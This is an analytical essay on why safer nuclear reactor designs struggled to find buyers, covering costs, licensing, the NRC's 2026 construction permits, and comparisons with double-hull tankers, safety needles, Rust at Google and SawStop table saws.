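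Rickover had a stake in this argument, since the Navy's water-cooled reactors were among the practical ones. Reactors today also get more than 60,000 megawatt-days from a ton of uranium, six times the figure in the memo's fuel example, which seemed unrealistic in 1953. Because some promises made on paper do come true after enough work, the memo is better read as a warning that the first owner pays for much of that work.

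The 1992 cost estimates fit Rickover's description fairly well. PRISM existed only on paper, and its maker's lowest figure was $1,000 per kilowatt. Canada had built many heavy water reactors, and the CANDU-3's manufacturer estimated $1,713. The committee suggested that the Canadian estimate was high partly because the company had real data, though it had also used a different cost model. The ABWR is an exception, because its estimate was low even though Japan was about to build two.

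The first plant of a new design could be finished late or run unreliably even if its safety systems worked. The committee doubted the construction schedules and had very little confidence in predictions of how often PIUS, the MHTGR or PRISM would be available to run. An AP-600 would cost $885 million at EPRI's price. If it were delayed for a year when nearly finished, interest at 10 percent would add close to $90 million, almost as much as its $105 million premium over a large conventional plant.

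Lenders had the same fears, so they refused to finance new nuclear projects. Slides from the 2003 Tulane Engineering Forum list the risks as design changes after work has started, regulatory changes, local opposition, and technical defects that appear only once the plant is running.

Small plants do offer a nervous buyer one advantage, a lower total cost. A 1,200-megawatt conventional plant at EPRI's price would have cost $1.56 billion. Westinghouse returned to this selling point in 2023 with the AP300, a 300-megawatt reactor based on the AP1000. Power Magazine reports that the company was aiming for $3,400 per kilowatt and a total under $1 billion.

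But one utility still has to build the first plant, and Cowan's work on lock-in suggests that the others can learn from the result for free. The committee concluded that PIUS, the MHTGR and PRISM would each need a first plant with federal support. It expected even the AP-600 to need federal money for its first order, although the design used familiar fuel and Westinghouse had tested the cooling systems extensively. Utilities later had little reason to think they had been too cautious. A South Carolina project to build two AP1000s stopped in 2017 after large cost overruns, and *Economics of nuclear power* (Touran, 2020) lists inexperience and unfinished detailed design among the causes of the trouble with American AP1000s.

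### Hardly anyone was buying reactors

No American utility ordered a reactor of any kind for decades after 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every order they had placed after 1973. This makes cost and risk a weaker explanation for the safer designs' failure, because utilities weren't buying other reactors either.

The slump began well before Three Mile Island. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled plans for nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Electricity sales had grown by 7.5 percent a year from 1963 to 1973, but over the next two decades they grew by only 2.6 percent a year. A utility starting a ten-year construction project could expect demand to double before it finished at the old rate, but to rise by less than a third at the new one.

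Nuclear construction costs were rising too, and gas later became a cheaper way to add capacity. Westinghouse set a lower cost target for the AP1000 in response to a deregulated market where the main competition came from outside nuclear power. A cheaper, less safe reactor might well have found no buyers either. No American utility ordered the ABWR, even though it was cheaper than the AP-600 on both sets of estimates in the 1992 survey.

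Weak demand probably hurt newcomers more than established companies. In 1996, 109 American reactors were running, so light water manufacturers could survive by selling fuel and maintenance, and Nuclear Engineering International describes suppliers shifting to that business. A company with no operating reactors to service had no such income to keep its engineers together until orders returned.

Asia is a better test, because utilities there were still buying reactors. The American Physical Society counted about 45 reactors under construction worldwide at the end of 1996, with more than half of the new capacity in South Korea, Japan, China and Taiwan. Japan had just put its first ABWR into commercial operation and was finishing a second, and Taiwan's state utility had ordered two more that year. These buyers had money and needed power, and they chose a large, improved conventional reactor.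 The comparison is not entirely fair, because the NRC did not approve the AP-600's design until September 1998. But Japan and South Korea kept expanding their nuclear programmes after that, and neither ordered an AP-600.

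## Did licensing help or hinder safer reactors?

The NRC certified the AP-600 in 1999, but no utility ordered one, so approval alone was not enough to sell a safer reactor. The more unusual designs of the 1980s were never certified. The NRC ended its early review of PIUS before completing it, and the MHTGR and the Integral Fast Reactor lost their federal funding before anyone applied to certify a commercial version.

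The NRC had written its rules with light water reactors in mind, which made approval slower and more expensive for other designs. But NRC staff also had safety questions that the developers could not yet answer.

### Rules for a different kind of reactor

Many of the rules required particular equipment. A design without that equipment needed an exemption or a new rule, even if its designers had removed the hazard the equipment guarded against. PIUS, for example, had no control rods. The MHTGR had no conventional containment, and its emergency cooling relied on air circulating naturally outside the reactor vessel instead of water pumped into the core.

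The AP-600 still had pumps for everyday use, but Westinghouse did not count on them in its accident analysis. In existing plants the NRC treated many such systems as "safety-related", which means they must meet its strictest standards. Applying those standards to the everyday systems in the AP-600 would have cancelled much of the saving from passive cooling. In December 1990 NRC staff listed the role of these systems as an emerging technical issue.

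Some rules that hurt newcomers had good reasons. The NRC had always insisted that a loss of coolant should strongly weaken the chain reaction, but in Canada's CANDU-3 it strengthens it. The 1992 National Research Council committee singled this out as a licensing problem, although earlier CANDU plants had run well. In this case the rule favoured the incumbent design, which had more intrinsic protection.

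Developers also had to pay to prove that their safety features worked. A 1974 law kept the NRC from developing complete new designs, so that it would never have to defend its own data. For the MHTGR, whose core would hold about nine billion coated fuel particles, the committee wanted evidence that mass-produced particles could retain their radioactive contents at 1,800 to 2,000°C for long periods. Oak Ridge did not expect to have the data before 1994.

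For PIUS, the MHTGR and PRISM, the committee thought the NRC would probably want to see a working plant before certifying each design. The developers made a similar assumption in their schedules. General Atomics hoped to run a demonstration MHTGR in 1998 and have the design certified in 2002. But utilities wanted designs that needed no prototype, so somebody else would have to pay for the first plant.

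The table shows how heavily the cost of development and approval would fall on a first plant that had to bear all of it.

| Design | Development cost | Added cost if one plant pays | Added cost if ten plants share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-600 (615 MW) | $400 million | $650 per kW | $65 per kW |
| MHTGR (538 MW) | $1 billion | $1,860 per kW | $186 per kW |

*The AP-600 figure is roughly what Westinghouse and the industry had spent by 2001. The MHTGR figure is its developers' estimate of what they still had to spend around 1990.*

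One MHTGR plant would have cost almost twice as much if its buyer had paid for the remaining development. Licensing accounts for only part of that development cost, which also includes engineering that any careful company would do without a regulator. Still, a first application requires considerable paperwork. TerraPower, an American company building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, held more than 60 meetings with the NRC before applying (Wilson, 2026, *Licensing of the Natrium Reactor and Construction Update*). It also got the agency to approve 15 reports on particular technical topics. Later buyers of the same design can reuse much of that work.

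### What the NRC expected in 1986

The NRC's commissioners knew their rules fitted new designs badly. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (1986), they invited developers to talk to the agency early and to propose their own safety criteria where the existing ones made no sense. They wanted reactors with simpler ways of shutting down and removing decay heat, preferably inherent or passive ones. They also wanted reactors to give operators more time to diagnose a problem and to keep several barriers between the fuel and the public.

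The commissioners required an advanced reactor to protect the public at least as well as a current light water reactor. They expected larger safety margins but did not make them compulsory. They set no limit on power density and no standard for containments. They favoured prototypes as a way to settle safety questions, but would decide case by case whether a design needed one.

One commissioner, James Asselstine, dissented, arguing that competition had already pushed designers to save money on containments and to raise power densities as far as materials allowed, and that encouragement would not reverse this. Some foreign regulators demanded four independent sets of safety equipment where the NRC demanded two. Asselstine did not want to leave future generations with reactors that, in a fleet of 100, had a 50 percent chance of a meltdown every 10 to 20 years. That is about 3.5 to 7 meltdowns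 per 10,000 reactor-years, several times the NRC's proposed goal of one.

Another commissioner, Frederick Bernthal, called the claims about containments and power density "scientifically insupportable". He thought detailed requirements were beyond the agency's mandate and ability, because nobody knew what the new reactors would look like. Some of them might need less containment than a light water reactor.

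Both had a point. A regulator that specified the hardware in advance could easily have ruled out good designs. But the minimum safety standard was no higher than for existing plants, so a utility gained little from exceeding it unless the NRC waived an expensive requirement in return. The commissioners suggested it might, writing that the number of requirements could depend on how many of the desired features a design had. The MHTGR's developers wanted the NRC to waive the containment requirement.

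### Could the MHTGR do without a containment?

The MHTGR would sit in an underground silo with no conventional containment. The Department of Energy argued that the coated fuel did the job of a containment. If the core could never get hot enough to damage the coatings, adding a containment would be expensive and would protect very few people.

The project could not easily absorb that cost. By the manufacturers' estimates, the MHTGR was already the most expensive of the ten designs in the 1992 survey, at $2,000 per kilowatt. Every $100 million spent on a containment for a four-module plant would have added $186 per kilowatt, or 9 percent.

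A containment might also have weakened the reactor's own protection against overheating. After an accident, decay heat would pass through the vessel wall to naturally circulating outside air or, if that failed, into the silo and the surrounding earth. A thick, sealed building could make it harder for this heat to escape. The committee warned that requiring a conventional containment could make the design less economical and its passive cooling less feasible.

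Even so, the committee was not convinced that the MHTGR could do without a containment structure, because nobody had shown that fuel damage was unlikely enough. It also wanted more study of whether air entering the core could weaken its support structure.

The two sides could disagree so much because almost all of a containment's value can come from the possibility that the designers have made a mistake. The developers estimated that accidents damaging the fuel would happen less than 0.01 times per million reactor-years. If they are right, a containment that stops nine releases out of ten prevents at most 0.009 releases per million reactor-years, which is hardly worth paying for. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the true rate is 100 per million, perhaps because the factory makes poor fuel. The containment then prevents about 0.9 releases per million reactor-years on average, a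 hundred times as many.

American fuel coatings did fall far short of the design's requirements in tests. Better fuel might eventually have justified leaving out the containment, but the committee was right not to accept that argument on the evidence it had. PRISM's designers had already given up some of the potential saving by putting a steel dome over their reactor. The NRC had not ruled on the MHTGR's containment by 1992, and Congress ended the programme in 1995.

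### Functional containment and Part 53

The NRC has since accepted the principle behind the MHTGR argument. In 2018 its commissioners agreed that reactors not cooled by water could rely on a "functional containment", a barrier or set of barriers that limits how much radioactive material can reach the environment. The applicant has to show that the whole set works well enough, but no single part has to be a pressure-tight building.

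X-energy's Xe-100, a pebble-bed reactor, uses this approach. Its barriers include the coatings on the fuel particles, the graphite around them and the steel vessel that holds the helium. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the company expects the fuel to justify an emergency planning zone with a radius of only 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional plant. With a zone that small, a chemical company could put the reactor next to the factory that uses its steam.

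But relying on the fuel in this way also removes protection. If the fuel fails in a way nobody predicted, there may be no strong building to contain the radioactive release and no detailed plan for evacuating people a few kilometres away. Regulators would be relaxing both safeguards based on the same evidence about the fuel.

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to create a licensing route for any type of reactor, and the NRC has since also written a new set of rules, called Part 53. An applicant starts with limits on radiation and risk, works out which accidents could exceed them, and identifies the features that will prevent this. It no longer has to request an exemption from every rule for light water reactors that doesn't fit its design. Companies can still use the older rules, Parts 50 and 52.

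Part 53 should reduce the trouble caused by rules about equipment that a reactor design doesn't have, but it does much less about a lack of data. An applicant who relies on a risk analysis still needs to know how often the parts fail, and there may be few records for a new type of reactor.

### Three construction permits in 2026

The NRC issued construction permits for three advanced reactor projects in 2026, all under Part 50. The third, issued on 9 November, was for four Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Seadrift, Texas, as Patel (2026) reports in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase*. The others were for TerraPower's Natrium in Wyoming and a BWRX-300 that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, may build at Clinch River.

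| | Natrium | BWRX-300 | Xe-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Kemmerer, Wyoming | Clinch River, Tennessee | Seadrift, Texas |
| Coolant | Sodium | Water | Helium |
| Electrical output (MW) | 345 | 300 | 4 × 80 |
| Permit | March | September | November |
| Length of review | 18 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| Older relatives | EBR-II, PRISM | SBWR | German pebble-bed reactors |
| Construction | Began in April | No date announced | No final decision |

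All three descend from the safer designs of the 1980s. Natrium uses metal fuel and a pool of sodium, as EBR-II did, and TerraPower developed it with General Electric's nuclear business, which had designed PRISM. The Xe-100 follows the small German pebble-bed designs and uses coated fuel like the MHTGR's.

The BWRX-300 is the closest to what utilities already know. It is a light water reactor with natural circulation and passive safety systems, and World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) traces it to an earlier General Electric design, the ESBWR. The ESBWR was an enlarged successor to the SBWR from the 1992 survey, but no design in the group descends from PIUS.

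The reviews were much faster than people had recently expected. Utility Dive noted in 2025 that the Clinch River review could last into 2028 on the NRC's generic schedule, but the NRC finished it in September 2026.

### What did the NRC leave for later?

Critics have focused on Natrium, which has no conventional containment even though PRISM had a steel dome. The NRC had planned a 27-month review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* says the NRC shortened the review because of pressure from Congress and the White House, including a presidential order that set an 18-month limit.

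The group's Edwin Lyman points out in *NRC's Rushed Approval* that the agency's staff had not decided whether the functional containment was good enough. The staff said the design and analysis were still preliminary. Lyman argues that adding a containment building after construction had started would be "utterly impractical", so the NRC might have no good remedy if it later found a problem. According to Common Dreams, he has also warned that regulators are relaxing requirements for small reactors in ways that "could cancel out any safety benefits from passive features".

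*Fission for Algorithms*, by the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), objects that AI companies' demand for electricity is being used to justify weaker standards and a less independent regulator.

The NRC rejects the charge that it cut corners. Its staff found "no safety aspects that would preclude issuing the construction permit", Wyoming Public Media (2025) reported. When the NRC (2026) announced the permit, its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the safety review "rigorous and independent". TerraPower still needs a separate operating licence to run the plant, and the staff can examine the finished design before granting one.

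Some of the speed has other explanations. TerraPower had settled many technical questions before it applied. Its design also puts tanks of molten salt between the reactor and the turbines, separating the generating equipment from the reactor's safety systems. Power Magazine reports that this separation let the NRC concentrate on the nuclear part of the plant.

Approving construction before the design is final is a normal part of the two-step process. It works best for a familiar reactor, because the regulator can largely predict the results of the final analysis. With a new type of containment, the regulator may not learn whether it is adequate until the owner has spent billions of dollars. The regulator could still refuse a licence then, but officials would face strong pressure to accept the plant as built. Lyman's complaint about timing is convincing, although it doesn't show that Natrium's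 barriers are inadequate.

### How much of the delay was licensing?

Licensing delayed the earlier designs. ABB waited 20 months for the NRC to start looking at PIUS. Westinghouse had hoped to have the AP-600 certified in 1994 but didn't get the certificate until December 1999. By then, electricity deregulation had made the plant too expensive.

But the delay raised the AP-600's price by much less than the price needed to fall. Suppose Westinghouse and its partners had already spent the full $400 million by 1994. Five more years of interest at 10 percent would have come to about $240 million, or $40 per kilowatt spread over ten plants. Adding the original $400 million brings the total to about $105 per kilowatt. The AP-600 was at least $500 per kilowatt above the new market target, so even free and instant approval would have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

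An earlier certificate seems unlikely to have helped Westinghouse sell the AP-600 in the United States before the market target fell, because utilities there were not ordering reactors. It might have allowed sales elsewhere.

Licensing probably mattered more for the MHTGR, PIUS and PRISM, because their developers needed new test data and probably a first plant before certification. But a sensible buyer would have wanted most of the same evidence. Even without a regulator, someone would have had to find out whether the MHTGR's fuel worked, and the reactor would still have been the most expensive in the survey.

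The 2026 permits offer a small test of what happens when approval comes quickly. TerraPower started building the month after it received its permit, with the federal government sharing the cost (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026). No one has yet committed to building the other two projects. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and a company executive told World Nuclear News that it would judge the project on "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability". TVA is still negotiating with its partners over who will pay for the first plant.

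## Which policies got safer designs adopted?

Someone has to pay for the first plant of a new reactor design. Some governments have subsidised the first buyers, and China's government built a plant itself. In other industries, governments have ordered everyone to switch to safer designs. Six cases give an idea of what each approach can do: the AP1000 reactor, China's HTR-PM reactor, double-hulled oil tankers, needles designed to prevent accidental injuries, memory-safe programming languages, and table saws that stop when they touch skin.

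Not all of these designs are intrinsically safe. Memory-safe languages come closest, because they rule out a class of programming errors in most code. A second hull is a passive barrier around oil that is still dangerous, and a saw brake is an added safeguard that has to detect a finger and stop the blade in time. But in all six cases, a safer product had to compete with one that was cheaper or more familiar.

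### Subsidies for the AP1000

After the AP-600 failed to sell, the American government tried to make sure that its larger successor, the AP1000, would sell. According to a critical history from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, makers of the AP1000 and its competitors promised plants that would cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt and take no more than 48 months to build.

In 2002 President George W. Bush announced a programme meant to have a new reactor running by 2010. The government shared the cost of finishing and licensing new designs, and the NRC certified the AP1000 in 2006, before any American utility had started building one. A 2005 law added loan guarantees and a tax credit for each kilowatt-hour generated. Officials expected that a few subsidised plants would prove the designs and that utilities would then order more without help.

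Utilities proposed more than 30 reactors, but federal money was not enough to get most of them built. In states where power companies competed on price, the projects still looked too risky. Elsewhere, utilities worried that state regulators would not let them charge customers for overruns. Only two projects, V.C. Summer in South Carolina and Vogtle in Georgia, reached construction, each with two AP1000s. Both states had passed laws letting the utilities charge customers from the day they decided to invest, rather than once the plant was running. These laws moved much of the risk from the utilities to their customers.

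Customers began paying in 2009 and 2010, and construction started in 2013. By 2015 both projects were far behind, and Westinghouse had to offer a fixed price to finish them. The price was much too low, and the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. The South Carolina project stopped that August. Vogtle's two reactors started commercial service in July 2023 and April 2024, after Georgia's customers had been paying for about 13 years. The reactors were six or seven years late and cost more than double the forecast.

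Passive safety and factory-made modules did not keep costs down, according to the Cato Institute's history, but this doesn't show that passive safety caused the overrun. Zio, Shirvan and colleagues (2025) report in *Nuclear power technology* that nuclear equipment accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of the cost of a large plant, and that most of the rest is installation and construction. Getting the nuclear equipment for free would therefore not have offset a doubling of the total cost.

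The four AP1000s that China ordered in 2007 were also years late, but the first began producing power in 2018, five years before the first at Vogtle. The state-owned buyers stayed with the design, and China has since started building more reactors based on it. American subsidies were supposed to lead to repeat orders like these, but they produced only two finished reactors in the United States.

Nobody can yet measure whether the AP1000 has prevented accidents. The six running reactors have operated for roughly 40 reactor-years without core damage. After *n* reactor-years without core damage, the true annual rate is probably below 3/*n*, so this record only rules out rates above about 7 or 8 percent per year. Westinghouse's calculated rate is far lower, at less than one in a million per year.

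### State construction and the HTR-PM

Chinese state-owned companies built the HTR-PM with Tsinghua University, so it did not have to attract a private buyer. Its two reactors share one turbine and are designed to produce 210 megawatts of electricity. The main drawback of its safer design is size, since the core needs about 30 times the volume of a pressurized water reactor's to produce the same heat. Construction began in 2012, and the plant first sent power to the grid in December 2021.

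Zio and colleagues report that the plant had a capacity factor of only 1 percent in its first two years on the grid, equivalent to about a week at full power. That is very low for a plant meant to sell electricity, but those years included commissioning and the 2023 cooling tests, so they are a poor guide to its later performance.

In August 2024 China approved a successor, a larger gas-cooled unit at Xuwei, partly to supply steam to chemical plants. The other ten reactors it approved that month were light water reactors. State funding paid for a full-size demonstration of passive cooling in this type of small modular reactor, which neither Germany nor the United States had managed. But it has not yet made the design a rival to light water reactors, even in a country that builds many reactors.

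The United States is now trying a mix of public and private money. Under a demonstration programme that began in 2020, the Department of Energy agreed to pay up to half the cost of the first plants for TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium and X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100. Technology companies that need electricity for data centres have added support. Amazon invested in X-energy in 2024, and Meta agreed in January 2026 to back up to eight Natrium reactors. Patel notes that the 2026 construction permit for the Xe-100 was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly six decades.

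These buyers mainly want a lot of reliable, low-carbon power, and the safer core comes with it. Zio and colleagues, who strongly favour nuclear power, doubt the buyers will get that reliability. They point out that sodium-cooled and high-temperature reactors have tended to run poorly, and that the Xe-100's first customer is a chemical company that needs steady output. They exaggerate when they call the Xe-100's technology the same as the HTR-PM's, since the reactors differ in size and detail. But it will still have to run much more steadily than the HTR-PM did at first.

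### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded 17 months later with the Oil Pollution Act. The law required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a rock or another ship can break the outer hull without reaching the oil. According to the National Academies, the law also banned single-hulled ships of 5,000 gross tons or more from American waters after 2010, but gave more time to those that already had a double bottom or double sides.

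A double hull needs more steel, and the space between the hulls holds ballast water instead of oil. Few owners had reason to pay for one voluntarily. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) describes a market in which even the largest companies controlled less than 5 percent of supply and all sold practically the same service. An owner who charged more for a safer ship could easily lose business, while much of the damage from a spill would fall on people who lived and fished along the coast. Requiring double hulls on every tanker calling at American ports raised costs for all these competitors.

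The long phase-out let owners use their existing ships for years before replacing them. Double-hulled ships made up 4 percent of the world's tankers in 1990 and 10 percent in 1994, and the National Research Council expected their share to rise quickly as ships built in the mid-1970s boom wore out. The law also had effects far beyond the United States. Clear Seas, a Canadian research centre, describes how the International Maritime Organization soon adopted its own double-hull requirements.

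Coast Guard investigations of accidents between 2001 and 2008 suggest that double hulls reduced the size of the average spill by 62 percent for tanker ships and 20 percent for tank barges. These figures compare spills after an accident has happened, which is the right comparison because a second hull doesn't make a ship less likely to hit something.

The hull requirement's effect on total oil spilled is much harder to determine. American spills fell between 1991 and 1995, when few tankers had double hulls. The National Academies committee attributed the drop to several changes, including greater awareness among shipowners. PWSRCAC, the citizens' council that monitors oil shipping in Prince William Sound, notes that spill rates were already falling.

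The same law gave owners a stronger financial reason to be careful by raising the limit on their liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of ship, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*. For a 100,000-ton tanker, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. Higher liability could have almost immediately changed how crews sailed existing ships, while the double-hull rule could only work as fast as owners replaced their fleets.

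### Safer needles for hospital workers

A nurse pricked by a used needle can catch HIV or hepatitis. Safety-engineered needles reduce this risk with a shield that covers the point after use or a spring that pulls it back into the syringe. These devices were on sale in the 1990s, but the injuries fell on workers rather than on the hospitals that bought the needles.

The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act, signed in November 2000, required employers to provide safer devices to workers at risk. Employers also had to involve frontline staff in choosing them, review their plans every year, and keep a log of injuries. Because the law obligated the buyers, manufacturers of safer needles gained a large market.

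In *Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act*, Phillips, Conaway and Jagger (2012) examined 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals in ten states from 1995 to 2005. They modeled the yearly injury rate per 100 full-time employees, allowing for an abrupt change in the trend. The rate had been rising before the law. It dropped by about 38 percent in 2001 (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 41 percent) and stayed well below its earlier level through 2005.

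A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes. The hospitals had volunteered their data, federal rules had required safer practices since 1991, and some hospitals had switched to safer needles before the law. But the drop coincided with a steep market shift towards safer devices and with more citations from workplace inspectors, and both are consistent with the law being responsible.

Surgeons can often stitch muscle and other deep tissue with blunt needles, which are much less likely to pierce a glove. Yet Relias Media's *5 years after needlestick law* reports that virtually no American operating rooms were using them five years after the needlestick law, though they were common in Japan. Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, in *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings versus Nonsurgical Settings*, compared injuries at 87 hospitals from 1993 to 2006 and found that surgical injuries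 rose relative to others after the law passed.

If something unrelated to the new devices had reduced injuries throughout hospitals, operating rooms should have improved too. The two studies share authors and cover much of the same period, so they are not fully independent. Still, injuries fell where hospitals adopted the devices and not where they mostly didn't, which makes the law a convincing explanation. The contrast also shows that a legal requirement can leave large gaps in adoption when users find the safer product inconvenient and inspectors pay little attention.

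### Memory-safe languages at Google

Programs written in C and C++ can contain mistakes in how they use memory. For example, a program might write past the end of the space set aside for some data, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take over a phone. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, checks for such mistakes and refuses to build a program that contains them. Programmers can turn off some of the checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4 percent of the Rust code in Google's Android operating system.

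Google adopted Rust for Android without a law requiring it. *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that Rust made up about 21 percent of new Android code in C, C++ and Rust that year. By 2025, Google's own programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, net of deletions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025 they made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent.

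*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates that Android's older C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. At that rate, the roughly five million lines of Rust in Android would contain about 5,000. Google had found one, which it fixed before release. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because much of the Rust code is new and people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if the Rust code contained 50 such vulnerabilities, its rate would still be about 100 times lower.

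Rust also saved Google's programmers work. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These figures are Google's own and don't come from a controlled experiment. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but the Rust projects might still have been easier.

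The savings can't explain why Google started using Rust, because it adopted the language for security and was surprised by how much faster the work went. They better explain the rapid growth in Rust use after 2023, when Google's data began to show that Rust code needed fewer revisions. Google also had more reason to care about security than a tanker owner had to care about spills. Customers suffer when someone breaks into their phones, but Google has to find and fix the flaws and protect its reputation.

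Rust was also easy to try on a small scale. Google could write a new component in Rust without changing the old C++ around it, so a disappointing result would have done little harm. A utility can't test a safer reactor design by replacing 5 percent of an existing reactor.

Google has also kept its added safeguards. The one Rust flaw, in software for reading images, was impossible to exploit because Android's memory manager already placed protected areas around blocks of memory.

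### The saw that stops for a finger

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a physics doctorate, invented a brake for table saws. The saw puts a small voltage on the blade, and the current changes when a finger touches it, because skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood. This triggers the brake, which jams an aluminium block into the blade and stops it in less than five milliseconds, leaving a small cut on the finger. Gass tested the brake on hot dogs and then on his own finger.

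Gass spent several years failing to license the brake to the big toolmakers, according to *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017). The CPSC is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that regulates household products. In LAist's *Sharp Edge*, Gass recalled the companies saying that "safety doesn't sell". The CPSC's chairman, however, declared that "safety is good business" when the agency gave the invention an award in 2001.

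Company executives also told reporters that retooling would cost tens of millions of dollars (Connecticut Public, 2006) and that customers might not pay for an unproven device. They worried that if they sold one saw with the brake, a customer injured by a saw without it could cite the safer model as proof that the company knew how to prevent the accident. Liability can therefore discourage a company from offering a safer product. But it can also encourage adoption. One injured user won $1.5 million from the toolmaker Ryobi, which had not adopted the brake.

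Gass and two colleagues began selling their own saws in 2004 under the name SawStop. Gass said that by about 2010 theirs was the country's best-selling cabinet saw, a large, expensive machine for workshops. The brake added about $100 to the cost of making a saw, which is around 3 percent of the price of a $3,000 cabinet saw but would roughly double the price of a $100 portable saw. Portable saws, also called bench saws, make up about 79 percent of sales.

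### Twenty-two years without a rule

Gass and others asked the CPSC in April 2003 to require this kind of protection on all table saws. By law, the agency must first consider whether the industry's voluntary standard is good enough. UL, which writes that standard, held votes in 2015 and 2016 on requiring saws to detect a finger and limit the cut. Both proposals failed, and Adler writes that industry participants voted overwhelmingly against the technology. In effect, companies that didn't make the safer saw had a say in whether the standard would require it.

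Instead, the industry relied on better blade guards, which the standard had required on new saws since 2010. But users take guards off to see the blade or make certain cuts. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that emergency departments treated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between. A study of accidents in 2017 suggested that saws meeting the new standard were about seven times safer. The agency gave this study less weight, since so large an improvement should have reduced the national total as more people bought the new saws. Careful people might also have been more likely to own the new saws.

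In 2023 the CPSC estimated that a rule requiring the new protection would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The main figures for bench saws, the cheapest type, look like this:

| Per bench saw | CPSC's estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an injury that needs medical treatment | 0.56% |
| Expected life of the saw | 10 years |
| Cost of injuries over that life | $3,503 |
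| Part of that cost the rule would prevent | $3,153 |
| Possible increase in price | $285–700 |

*Injury costs include pain and suffering, which the agency valued using jury awards.*

By these figures, a bench saw has about a 5 percent chance of causing a treated injury over its life, and the brake is worth several times what it adds to the price. The saw's user suffers most of the harm, unlike a reactor's owner. Adler estimated that other people pay about $1 billion of the roughly $4 billion in yearly costs, through insurance and taxes. If users bear the other three-quarters, the brake is worth about $2,400 to the average owner and costs at most $700.

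Most buyers still choose a saw without it. Adler argues that people underestimate risks they think they can control, and assume that products on sale must be safe. Many woodworkers told the agency that they understood the danger and wanted to decide for themselves. The benefit also varies widely around the average, because someone who makes a few cuts a year gains much less than a contractor. Some buyers are probably right to refuse, but it seems unlikely that most have weighed the risk accurately.

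A stronger objection was that a rule could give SawStop a monopoly. Bosch had sold a saw that used a different mechanism to drop the blade out of the way. SawStop complained that the saw infringed its patents, and in January 2017 a federal trade agency banned Bosch from importing it. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up one important patent if the rule took effect, then sued another competitor, Felder, over three others. Feldman and Dziak (2024) called the company a "gatekeeper" in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*. Rivals also claimed that SawStop had refused their requests for licences, as ToolGuyd reported in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*.

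The CPSC could have required the protection but had no power to make SawStop license its patents. It hoped three years' notice would give other companies time to invent alternatives. Opponents in Congress proposed waiting until five years after the patents expired or became available to other manufacturers, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. State bills in California and Illinois had already stalled over similar complaints about patents and prices.

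The agency withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* explains that its new leaders no longer wanted rules that raise costs unnecessarily or restrict choice and competition. SawStop's saws remain on sale. In its 2023 proposal, the CPSC cited company data on more than 7,000 activations of the brake, none of which ended in a severe injury. But too few people own the saws to have visibly changed the national injury figures.

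### Mandates, money, accidents and better products

Safer tankers and needles needed a mandate because much of the harm from less safe ones fell on people other than the buyers. Safer versions of cheap table saws probably need one too, although the main obstacles there are price and how buyers judge the risk. The two reactors needed public money, and the American AP1000s also needed money from electricity customers.

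A mandate would have been a poor substitute for that money. When Congress required double hulls, companies still had to ship oil, so they bought the safer ships. But a utility allowed to build only passively safe reactors might build a gas plant instead.

Accidents have also affected these industries differently. The Exxon Valdez spill led directly to the tanker law, and Americans went on importing oil. Zio and colleagues write that after Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and new construction in the United States slowed dramatically. The accident made every kind of reactor harder to sell, including the AP1000, which was designed to cope with a loss of power like the one at Fukushima. No single disaster prompted the needle law or Google's switch to Rust.

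Rust is the clearest case of a safer product that was also better. SawStop's cabinet saws are a partial case, because the company's safety brake sold well where it added little to the price.

How quickly a safer design spreads also depends on how long the old one lasts. Hospitals use a needle once, so injuries could fall within a year of the law. Tankers last for decades, and Congress allowed 20 years or more to replace them. Even if the saw rule had been adopted, many people would have kept their old bench saws for another ten years.

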